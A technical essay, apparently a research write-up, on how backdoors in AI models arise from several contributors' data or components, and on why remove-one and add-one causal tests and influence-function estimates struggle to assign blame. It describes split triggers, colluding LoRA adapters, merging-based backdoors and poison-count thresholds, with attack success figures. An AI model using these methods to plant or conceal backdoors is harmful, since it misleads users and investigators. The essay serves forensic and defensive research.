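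The backdoor would not exist without A's photographs. Without B's, it would probably remain and become easier to set off, since either dot might be enough. The attack success rate might even rise, because Huang's team found that additional some-key examples could slightly lower it. An investigator who ran the remove-one test and measured only the complete trigger would therefore conclude that B had done nothing or had weakened the backdoor. To see that B's photographs had made the backdoor precise, and so harder to discover, the investigator would also have to test photographs with a single dot.

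The coalition value $v(S)$ measures success with the complete trigger, so it reflects who made the model give the wrong answer but doesn't reflect who kept the fault hidden. One could define a second value from the false activation rate, and the two values would place A and B very differently.

A search for wrong labels would not flag B either, since all of B's labels are correct. B could also be innocent. A hospital whose doctors mark lesions with a blue pen would supply much the same photographs without knowing anything about A's, and the measurements could not distinguish it from an accomplice.

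### Components that are harmful only together

Contributors can also train whole models separately and combine them afterwards, without pooling any data. In model merging, each contributor starts from the same pretrained model, with parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and trains it for a task of its own, which gives parameters $\theta_i$. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, write the merged model in a form equivalent to

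$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}})$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the weight that contributor $i$'s changes receive. As in federated averaging, the parameters add up and the behaviour need not.

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, showed this with adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that a user loads on top of an existing model. One adapter improved the model's handling of Shakespearean style, and the other improved its mathematics. Ding tested the adapters separately and together on three open chat models, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. On one set of requests, no model gave a harmful answer with either adapter alone. With both loaded, the models gave harmful answers to 98% to 100% of the requests according to one automated judge, and to 80% to 91% according to another.

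Results on the second, harder set of requests are less clear, because the models sometimes complied with those even without an adapter. The table has the second judge's figures.

| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

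The presence of the other adapter, rather than a signal in the input, activates this behaviour, so it is a backdoor only in a loose sense.

Ding also tested whether merging any two adapters would have the same effect, by combining each colluding adapter with an unrelated one for writing code. The rates of harmful compliance were 16.4% and 4.3%, far below those of the matching pair. But the unrelated adapter alone raised the rate from 5.6% to 16.0%. The identical starting rate suggests that this test used the Llama model and the harder requests. If so, each colluding adapter alone made that model safer, and the innocent one made it less safe. Someone who tested the three adapters one at a time would then have suspected the innocent supplier most.

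Testing combinations instead quickly takes a lot of computation. Ding gives the example of a public collection of 10,000 adapters, which contains about 50 million pairs. A harmful set could also have more than two adapters.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, created a backdoor with an ordinary trigger by merging whole models. The attack success rate was no better than random guessing on each separate model, but close to 100% after merging. The result held for image classifiers, text classifiers and language models across 12 datasets, and the detection methods they tried did not reliably find anything wrong with the separate models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, report the same pattern for safety, with separately safe language models becoming unsafe when merged.

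These experiments show that parts that are harmless alone can do harm together. But Ding trained the two adapters jointly, and Wang and colleagues did the same with their models, so that each part would pass inspection alone. Ding's test with the unrelated adapter gives some reason to think that strangers would be unlikely to produce a matching pair by accident, although one adapter is a small sample. If so, finding two components that fit together this way is some evidence that they had a common designer. It would not implicate the user who merged them, even though the merge was also necessary for the harm.

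BadMerging, by contrast, needs only one bad component. Zhang and colleagues found that existing backdoors mostly disappeared in a merge, with attack success rates below 20%, because merging scales down each contributor's changes. They designed a backdoor to survive the scaling, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time even though every other model in the merge came from an honest provider. In principle, the remove-one and add-one tests should both identify the attacker.

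Even so, the fault can appear in a task handled by another contributor's model. In one of the researchers' examples, the attacker supplied a model that sorts small photographs into 100 everyday categories. The merged model then misread a speed-limit sign with the trigger on it as a stop sign. An investigator would probably first suspect the provider of the traffic-sign model, who was honest.

### Facts that no single document states

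Training data can also have a joint effect without any poisoned examples, if a model infers something from many documents that none of them states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short documents about a hidden fact. In one task, each document gave the distance or direction between a known city and an unknown place with a name like "City 50337". A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney only puts the place somewhere on a very large circle, but distances from several cities together identify it as Paris.

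They trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 such documents about five hidden cities, then asked it which city each name stood for, with none of the documents in the prompt. It answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had learned to choose the food typical of a hidden city, giving the right answer an average probability of 57% when the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries.

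In four other tasks, the models inferred the bias of a coin from single flips, simple arithmetic functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, an unnamed mixture of two functions, and hidden true-or-false values from their sums. The coin task shows most clearly how many documents a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4, although the models' answers were not very accurate in absolute terms.

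The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 could state most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones. It was only slightly better than the baseline at combining two functions that it had learned separately. On mixtures of functions, it did better than chance but still poorly, and results varied with the wording of the question. Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to make such inferences in situations relevant to safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. Their judgement was about models available in 2024 and may not hold for current ones. GPT-4 did consistently better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks they gave to both.

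Two studies extend the finding. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reversed the order, teaching a model facts first and then training it on examples that those facts would explain. GPT-4o could connect the examples with the earlier facts for only some behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes related work in which models that learned to follow a pattern in their choices, such as always taking the risky option, could sometimes then describe themselves as risky.

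The study of GPT-4o also cites evidence that models learn more from sources that the rest of the training data shows to be reliable. If so, the effect of one contributor's documents depends partly on whether other contributors' documents agree with them.

None of this work planted a backdoor. No single distance is enough to identify Paris, and probably none is necessary either. Each hidden city has about 5,000 documents, so losing one would hardly affect the model, and a remove-one test on single documents would find nobody responsible. With a composite trigger, by contrast, the attacker's answer depends on every key.

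This could change with how the documents are divided among contributors. If each contributor held a random share of the distances, a model could probably still locate the unknown city without any one share. If the same data were split so that three contributors each held distances from only one known city, every share would be essential, because distances from two known cities usually leave two possible locations. This argument is geometric, not experimental, and a model that expects a famous city might not need the third set of distances.

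### Which of these had several contributors

Of the cases described so far, only the split image triggers involved training data from several contributors, and one simulated attacker directed all the malicious contributors. The harmful pairs of adapters and models arrived as separate components, but one designer trained them together. One party wrote all the examples for the composite triggers, and one research team wrote all the documents about hidden cities.

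None of these experiments shows independent data contributors producing a backdoor that needs every contributor's data. Such a backdoor may be possible, and researchers may not have looked for it much. A survey by Duddu, He and colleagues, *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, covers attackers who poison a model to help someone else attack it after training, and attackers who share what they learn by querying a finished model. Its framework does not include several parties who each supply part of the training data.

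## Joint need, redundancy and thresholds

Even without an experiment on independent poisoners, one can work out what the usual causal tests would find. Both tests compare two values of $v$, the strength of the backdoor after training with a given set of contributors. Let $N$ be everyone who took part, $H$ the contributors known to be honest, and $i$ a suspect. The remove-one effect $R_i$ and the add-one effect $A_i$ are

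$$R_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}), \qquad A_i = v(H \cup \{i\}) - v(H)$$

The remove-one effect is how much weaker the backdoor would have been without $i$, given what everyone else did. The add-one effect is how strong a backdoor $i$ could have planted if all the other contributors had been honest. An investigator can run the remove-one test without knowing who is honest, but the add-one test needs some data the investigator already trusts.

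Researchers usually treat the first test, retraining without one training example, as the standard. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "conceptual gold standard", which methods that need less compute only estimate.

### Four contributors

Suppose all four hospitals poisoned some of their photographs, and the project also trained on a clean public collection, which serves as $H$. For simplicity, let the strength be 1 when the backdoor works fully and 0 when there is no backdoor, ignoring the few errors that a clean model makes anyway. The table shows how $v$ depends on the number of hospitals that train alongside the public collection, for four possible patterns.

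| Pattern | None | One | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The backdoor needs all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two are enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four hospitals' contributions are jointly needed when the backdoor works only with all of them. Removing any one hospital then lowers the backdoor's strength from 1 to 0, so each has a remove-one effect of 1. These effects sum to 4, although the backdoor's strength is 1. The add-one test gives each hospital 0, because none can plant the backdoor alone.

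When any one hospital is enough to plant the backdoor, the contributions are redundant and the results are reversed. Removing one hospital changes nothing because the other three keep the backdoor working, so every remove-one effect is 0. Each hospital alone produces the full backdoor, so every add-one effect is 1. An investigator who ran only the remove-one test would wrongly clear all four hospitals.

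If the effects add, both tests give every hospital 0.25, which is the fixed amount $e_i$ in the simple sum from the first section. It would be convenient if the reverse held too, so that agreement between the tests showed that the effects add. With two suspects it does. If the tests agree on hospital A, then $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\}) = v(\{A\}) - v_0$, where every group also includes the public collection and $v_0$ is the strength with that collection alone. Rearranging gives

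$$v(\{A,B\}) - v_0 = \left[v(\{A\}) - v_0\right] + \left[v(\{B\}) - v_0\right]$$

Agreement between the two tests proves less when there are three or more suspects. If any two of the four hospitals are enough to plant the backdoor, removing one leaves three, which still plant it, and adding one to the honest data has no effect. Both tests therefore give every hospital a score of 0, even though the backdoor is at full strength.

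Equal add-one and remove-one effects do imply that effects add if the contributors only ever overlap, meaning that a newcomer never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. The add-one effect is then the most that a contributor can add to any group, and the remove-one effect is the least, so if the two are equal, the contributor adds the same amount to every group. The same holds if contributors only ever reinforce each other, with the most and the least swapped. This reasoning does not apply to the "any two" pattern, because the second hospital reinforces the first while the third and fourth are superfluous.

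Attackers can aim for this pattern. The secret-sharing attack described earlier can survive the loss of one contributor, so it would defeat the remove-one test. The add-one test might still identify the attackers, because single pieces of a trigger often work well on their own.

### A threshold of 250 documents

The same difficulty can arise when poisoned data don't come in pieces. Suppose a language model learns a backdoor if and only if its training data contain at least 250 poisoned documents, no matter who supplied them. Five contributors supply 60 each, for a total of 300. Removing any one contributor would leave 240, which is too few, so each is decisive and has a remove-one effect of 1.

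If each contributor instead supplies 70 documents, the total is 350, and 280 remain when any one leaves, so nobody is decisive. All five have done slightly more to plant the backdoor than before, yet none of them is now to blame under the remove-one test. None is to blame under the add-one test in either case, because neither 60 nor 70 documents reach the threshold of 250.

In general, a contributor with $n_i$ of the $T$ poisoned documents is decisive for a threshold $\tau$ when

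$$T - n_i < \tau \le T$$

Small differences in $n_i$ can change which contributors the remove-one test identifies. If one of the five supplies 70 documents and the others 60 each, the total is 310. Removing one of the others leaves exactly 250, which is enough, while removing the larger contributor leaves 240, so ten extra documents make that contributor the only decisive one. If instead one contributor supplies 200 documents and four supply 20 each, the test identifies only the large contributor, even though that contributor needed at least three of the small ones to plant the backdoor.

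An investigator can find redundant contributors by removing several at once. When five contributors supply 70 documents each, removing any two leaves 210, too few to sustain the backdoor. Testing the pairs takes up to ten more training runs, one for each pair. With 30 contributors there are 435 pairs and 142,506 groups of five, and the investigator doesn't know in advance how large a group to try.

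### How many poisoned documents it takes

The number 250 comes from an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so larger models got more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models with each number, for 72 models in all.

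The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Its strength was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, which is high when the text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 counted as a successful attack, because the text had visibly degraded by then. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked with more than 20 times as much clean text.

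If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, a small contributor cannot excuse itself on the grounds that the dataset is large. Sixty poisoned documents count as much towards the threshold in a large dataset as in a small one.

However, Souly's team tried only three counts, so the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250. If it were 200, none of the five contributors with 60 documents each would be decisive, because the other four would still supply 240. The experiment also used pooled data and did not divide the poisoned documents among contributors. In federated learning the server averages updates, so a document count would not carry over directly.

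The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data alongside 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. In one test, a trigger made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, and the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. But changing one training setting moved the number needed from 20 to 90. Whether a contributor's 30 examples were decisive could therefore depend on a setting chosen by whoever ran the training.

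In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), on backdoors in AI agents that use software tools, gives some idea of how far the finding extends. It reports 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters and counts a run as successful if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however little clean data there was, and success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data showed no steady relation to success. This supports the idea that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but the number needed was much higher than in the fine-tuning tests of 2025.

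*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives less support to the idea of a universal number of poisoned documents. It poisoned 0.01% or 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token training corpus, and after three further stages of training the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. If the rates refer to tokens, the lower one means about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the earlier experiment's 250 documents. The two results don't contradict each other, because the behaviour here was more complex and the further training may have removed much of it. The study also trained only one model for each setting.

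### When success rises gradually

Real backdoors don't switch on at exactly the 250th document. Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their fine-tuning results, and the one for the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the total number of examples. The rate starts near zero, climbs steeply and levels off at 86%. The table applies the equation to five equal contributors and 10,000 examples in all. It ignores the small change in $n$ when a contributor leaves.

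| Poisoned examples from each | Attack success rate with all five | Remove-one effect of each | Sum of the five | Add-one effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.8% | 17.1 points | 85 points | 0.5 points |
| 6 | 77.8% | 10.6 points | 53 points | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 84.1% | 4.2 points | 21 points | 5.5 points |

The remove-one test works better with a gradual curve than with a sharp threshold, because no contributor is simply decisive or irrelevant, but the problem remains in a milder form. As each contributor supplies more poison, its remove-one effect falls from 17 points to 4. With four examples each, the effects sum to far more than the backdoor's total effect, and with eight each they sum to only a quarter of it. In the last row, the two tests give similar answers even though the effects don't sum to anywhere near the total.

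These figures illustrate the shape of the curve and are not predictions. The equation came from an automated search through possible formulas, and Souly's team warns that a slightly different dataset would have produced another one. The equation also treats all poisoned examples as interchangeable, but the pieces of a split trigger are not.

The curve may also describe an average over runs that mostly either succeed or fail. *SilentCall* found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a run acquired the backdoor, but not how strong the backdoor then was. If so, a single retraining proves little. Suppose 77.8% of runs succeed with all five contributors and 67.2% with four, as in the middle row. An investigator would need roughly 270 runs with the suspect and 270 without to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance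 of detecting a real difference).

### What several corrupted contributors can always do

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved a result about poisoning that doesn't depend on the learning method. In their model, $m$ parties supply training examples in turn, and a fixed procedure trains a model on all the examples. An attacker corrupts $k$ of the parties at the start. Each example from a corrupted party must still come from a distribution within a distance $p$ of that party's honest one. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With $p = 1$ the attacker controls the corrupted parties' data completely, and with $p = 0.1$ about nine in ten of their examples are still honest.

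Take any bad property of the finished model, such as misreading one particular photograph, that would occur with probability $\mu$ without an attack. Mahloujifar and his co-authors proved that some attack raises the probability to about

$$\mu^{\,1 - pk/m}$$

In one example, an attacker who fully controls half the parties raises the chance of a bad result from 1% to 10%. If the corrupted parties kept 90% of their data honest, the guaranteed increase would be only to about 1.26%.

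Roughly, whenever it is a corrupted party's turn, the attacker draws a possible example, simulates how training might continue, and tends to keep examples that lead to the bad result. No example is mislabeled, and the party could have supplied each one honestly, so an inspector checking them one by one would find nothing altered.

The formula also shows how contributions can multiply instead of adding. With four parties, $\mu = 0.01$ and $p = 1$, corrupting one, two, three or four of them guarantees a probability of 3.2%, 10%, 31.6% or 100%. Each further party multiplies the previous figure by 3.16, so the first adds about 2 points and the last about 68. The proof averages over all groups of $k$ parties and shows that at least one group does this well, but it does not identify that group, so these figures are not the effects of particular contributors.

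The bound is also less useful for backdoors than for ordinary errors, because it amplifies a weakness that already exists. A clean model will almost never react to an obscure trigger as an attacker wants. If the chance of that were one in a million, the bound would guarantee an attacker who controls half the parties only a one-in-a-thousand chance. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on specific systems achieve more. Their attacker must also be able to draw samples resembling every party's data. They defend this as the cautious assumption to make about security.

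Even when the attack works, some bad results would have happened without it. In one example, 1 run in 100 goes wrong by chance and 10 in 100 go wrong under attack, so there is about a 1 in 10 chance that the attackers made no difference to a given bad model.

### Honest data counts too

$v(S)$ can change when honest contributors join or leave, even though they didn't plant the backdoor. In the poison-count experiments, the amount of clean data made little difference as long as it was mixed at random with the poisoned examples. The clean data's timing and content mattered more.

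When Souly's group put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. The group also took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with the backdoor that made the model answer in German, and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate below 30%. If an honest contributor supplied data like that, retraining without it would make the backdoor stronger, so the data's remove-one effect would be negative.

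The order of the data can also change the threshold. Souly and colleagues found that twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, even though a backdoor planted at the beginning had to persist through the clean training that followed. They had no good explanation for this. If contributors supply their data at different times, an investigator would have to retrain in the original order, and $v(S)$ is not fully defined without that order.

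Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models trained to answer in German when the user had a particular name. The poisoned examples had that name in the prompt, and the clean examples had other names or none. The models learned the behaviour from a mixture of poisoned and clean examples but not from either alone. With a fixed set of poisoned examples, Gemma-3-4b-it's rate of German answers rose from 0% without clean data to 98.7% with the most clean data. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones produced a rate of at most 4.0% in the main experiment, although another run reached 74.0% with 100,000 poisoned examples alone.

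If hospital A supplied the poisoned examples and hospital D the clean ones, the backdoor would need both. The remove-one test would give A and D the same effect, even though D supplied only correct data. The add-one test separates them only if the investigator already knows which one is honest. If the investigator starts from D's data as the trusted set, adding A's data creates the backdoor, and A looks guilty. An investigator who wrongly trusted A's data would get the same result for D.

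In other cases, clean data mainly keeps the backdoor hidden. In *SilentCall*, the clean examples kept the model from misbehaving without the trigger, and a model trained on more poisoned than clean examples was easy to catch. Like hospital B's single-dot photographs in the previous section, the clean examples would hardly change $v(S)$.

Removing a contributor also removes its clean data, which may be most of what it supplied. An investigator could remove the whole contribution and retrain to test what would have happened if the contributor had never joined, or remove only the poisoned part to test what would have happened if it had supplied only clean data. The two retrainings could give different results. In federated averaging, the remaining contributors also gain weight when one leaves. With five equal contributors, each remaining one rises from 20% to 25% of the average, which may strengthen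 any poisoner who stays.

The table gives the results of both tests for the patterns above, with backdoor strength on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pattern | Remove-one effect | Add-one effect |
|---|---|---|
| Four contributors whose effects add equally | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| The backdoor needs all four | 1 each | 0 each |
| Any one of four is enough | 0 each | 1 each |
| Any two of four are enough | 0 each | 0 each |
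| Threshold of 250, five contributors with 60 documents | 1 each | 0 each |
| Threshold of 250, five contributors with 70 documents | 0 each | 0 each |
| Threshold of 250, one contributor with 200 documents and four with 20 | 1 for the largest, 0 for the others | 0 each |
| Gradual curve, five contributors with 6 examples | 0.11 each | 0.02 each |
| Poison that works only alongside an honest contributor's data | 1 for the poisoner and 1 for the honest contributor | 1 for the poisoner, if the investigator trusts the right data |
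| Honest data that weakens the backdoor | Negative for the honest contributor | 0 for the honest contributor |

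## Estimating the effect of a group of training examples

Few investigators could afford to retrain a large model for every group of suspects, let alone several times for each group. Researchers in training data attribution therefore usually take one trained model and estimate how it would have differed without some of its data. Their methods score how much training examples or sources affected a model's output. The standard tool is the influence function. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in 2017 (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*).

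### From a small reweighting to a score

Suppose the hospitals' model has parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training photographs, where the loss $\ell_j(\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on photograph $j$. An investigator wants to know how the model would differ without a group $G$ of the photographs. In the derivation that Heo and colleagues give, the first step is to add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the photographs in the group:

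$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta) + \epsilon \sum_{j \in G} \ell_j(\theta) \right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary model. With $\epsilon = -1/n$, the extra term cancels the group's part of the average, which amounts to training without the group.

The second step finds how far the parameters move as $\epsilon$ goes from $0$ to $-1/n$. At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero, and it stays zero as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives the speed at which the parameters move at $\epsilon = 0$, and multiplying the speed by the distance $-1/n$ gives

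$$\hat\theta_{-G} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in G} u_j, \qquad u_j = H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-G}$ denotes the parameters after training without the group. The gradient $\nabla \ell_j$ is the direction in which the loss on photograph $j$ rises fastest, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing photograph $j$ moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on that photograph, and they move furthest in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains.

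The third step turns this shift into a change in a target $f$, which can be any smooth number computed from the model. The hospitals could use the loss on dotted photographs of suspicious lesions, with "harmless" as the right answer. That loss is low when the backdoor is strong, so if removing some photographs would raise it, they supported the backdoor. For a small shift, the change in $f$ is about its gradient times the shift:

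$$\hat I(G) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top \sum_{j \in G} u_j = \sum_{j \in G} \hat I(j)$$

The group's score is the sum of its members' scores because the second and third steps each approximate a curve with a straight line, and straight-line effects add. The true effect of retraining without a group does not necessarily equal the sum of the effects of removing each member alone.

Adding up the first-order scores of a hospital's photographs therefore gives one fixed number for that hospital, whichever other hospitals take part. This is the simple sum from the first section. Because the number doesn't depend on the other hospitals, it can't show that contributions are jointly needed or redundant.

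The sum does reduce the computation needed. The formula uses only the group's total gradient, so Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, computed one gradient per group instead of one per example. Their versions of three existing methods ran up to 50 times faster. They also argue that a score for a single example may mean little in a very large dataset. One example in billions is unlikely to change the model detectably, and some training algorithms guarantee that it won't. A contributor with thousands of examples is a more sensible unit. But Ley and colleagues were considering groups of similar examples, and a contributor's examples can differ widely.

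In 2019, Koh and three co-authors examined summing scores over a group, mostly on linear classifiers. Ley and colleagues report that the predicted effects of large groups correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects. But even with a strong correlation, every estimate could be too small or too large, which matters when estimating how much of a backdoor one party caused.

The derivation also assumes that training reached an exact minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. Large networks rarely meet these conditions, so practical versions replace $H$ with an approximation that can be inverted. The straight-line approximation is most accurate for tiny changes, and removing a hospital that holds 40% of the photographs is a large change.

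### A term for pairs

Heo's group kept the first two steps and made the third more accurate by including the curvature of the target. Writing $u_G$ for the sum of the $u_j$ in the group and $H_f$ for the Hessian of the target, their estimator is

$$\hat I(G) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top u_G + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_G^\top H_f\, u_G$$

The first term is the old score. The second expands into a sum over pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself. Each pair contributes $u_j^\top H_f\, u_k$, which is usually positive when the two examples push the model in similar directions.

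Summing first-order terms understates the effect of removing useful near-duplicates and overstates the effect of adding them. Suppose removing one photograph raises the target loss by 0.12, of which 0.10 is the first-order term and 0.02 the second-order term. Removing two identical copies doubles the shift in the parameters, which doubles the first term to 0.20 and quadruples the second to 0.08, so the loss rises by 0.28. The first-order sum gives only 0.20. Adding two new copies instead changes the sign of the first term but not the second, so the loss falls by 0.12, while the first-order sum gives a fall of 0.20.

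For a simple two-class model, Heo and colleagues worked out the sign of the pair term exactly: two similar examples overlap if they have the same label and reinforce each other if they have different labels. They extended the same structure to deep classifiers but did not try their estimator on a backdoor. If the structure carries over to backdoors, poisoned photographs with the same mark and the same false label should overlap, even when they come from different hospitals. Photographs with both dots and the label "harmless" should reinforce, and be reinforced by, correctly labelled photographs with one dot, as the experiments on composite triggers also suggest.

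They tested it on six pairs of dataset and model. Two used the MNIST digits, one with logistic regression and the other with a small network. Three used small networks, one on clothing images and two on sets of numerical measurements. The last used ResNet-9, a compact image network, on CIFAR-10. For each pair they formed 50 groups, usually of 400 examples, by taking a random example and the examples on which the model's output was most similar. They retrained without each group, measured the change in test loss, and checked how well each estimator ranked the groups by their true effects.

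The first-order score ranked the groups well on MNIST but hardly better than chance on the harder pairs. The estimator with the pair term had the highest rank correlation on all six, and its largest gain over the first-order score was 0.67. Basu, You and Feizi had proposed a different second-order correction in 2020, which adds curvature to the movement of the parameters in the second step. That correction was unstable in the same tests, and combining it with the pair term changed little in some cases and made the results substantially worse in others. Heo and his co-authors think this is because a deep network's minimum may not move smoothly as the weights on its data change, and they note that Basu's group had also found its correction less accurate on non-linear models.

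This is good evidence that pairs matter in groups of similar examples, where researchers already knew that adding up individual effects fails. It is weaker evidence about blame, because ranking the groups correctly does not give the size of any group's effect, and the data contained no backdoor.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The examples with the highest first-order scores gave an average of 57.3 across seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice. Examples chosen using the estimator with the pair term gave 66.9. High-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so the top of a first-order list can fill up with one kind of example. An investigator who reads only the top of such a list might find the contributor whose poisoned examples fill it and overlook others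 whose examples look different.

### Why pairs do not settle the four-hospital case

A pair term cannot represent an effect that appears only when three or four contributors leave together. The table illustrates this with the four hospitals from the previous section. It assumes that the pairwise formula exactly matches the true result of removing each hospital and each pair, and shows how far the formula then predicts the backdoor's strength will fall from 1 when larger groups are removed.

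| Pattern | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | All four removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough: true fall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any one is enough: pairwise prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two are enough: true fall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two are enough: pairwise prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The backdoor needs all four: true fall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The backdoor needs all four: pairwise prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

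If any one hospital's data is enough to plant the backdoor, removing one, two or three hospitals changes nothing. Every single-hospital and pair term is then zero, so the formula predicts that removing all four would also change nothing. Like the remove-one test, it assigns no blame to any hospital.

If the backdoor needs data from all four hospitals, removing any one hospital's data eliminates it, so each single term is 1. Removing two has the same effect as removing one, so each pair term is −1. For removing all four, the four single terms and six pair terms sum to −2, so the formula predicts that the backdoor would become three times as strong.

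A full description of four contributors has 15 terms: four for single hospitals, six for pairs, four for triples and one for the whole group. The number roughly doubles with each new contributor. An actual influence estimate uses less information than the table assumes, because it is based only on the slope and curvature of the target at the finished model, and redundant poison may leave both close to zero there. But a smooth loss rarely becomes completely flat, so it may retain a faint signal where the attack success rate shows none.

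### Two scores can answer different questions

Attribution methods often rank the same training examples differently, and researchers tend to explain this as approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that many methods also estimate different quantities. They consider a claim about influence incomplete unless it specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the data, and the process by which the model responds to that change. Blaming hospital B requires all three choices. The behaviour could be the attack success rate or a smoother substitute, the change could be deleting B's photographs or giving them less weight, and the process could be retraining from scratch or adjusting the finished model.

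To separate the two sources of disagreement, they used logistic regression on clothing images, where they could compute the true effects very accurately. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking examples by their effect on a test image's loss and by their effect on the raw score of its correct class gave a $\tau$ of 0.41. Rankings from deleting an example and from giving it more weight were similar when the extra weight was tiny (0.98) and less similar when it was larger (0.77). Rankings from a single model update and from full re-optimisation were almost unrelated (0.04), although each contained little error as a measure of its own effect. In a small neural network on CIFAR-10, even deleting and upweighting an example gave unrelated rankings.

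Their backdoor experiment bears more directly on blame. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase appeared in one kind of context and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same kind of trigger in a different context, with the correct answer, and the other 4,000 had no trigger. After training, the model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of questions with the trigger in the harmful context and answered about 94% of the control questions correctly.

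The task was to rank the harmful examples above all others. Rankings were judged by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 here for a random one. The most successful method, TracIn, sums gradient similarities over several saved versions of the model. With only the measure of behaviour changed, it reached 0.87 using the model's raw score for the attacker's answer, 0.48 using the loss over the whole response, and 0.10 using the loss over the explanation. The choice of which failure to investigate mattered as much, since the 0.87 fell to 0.31 when the question no longer contained the trigger.

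Li and colleagues then removed the 500 examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. The table gives averages over three runs.

| How they chose the 500 examples to remove | Share of the harmful examples removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All the harmful examples | 100% | 5.0% |
| TracIn, score of the attacker's answer | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, lead of that answer over its rivals | 74.7% | 5.1% |
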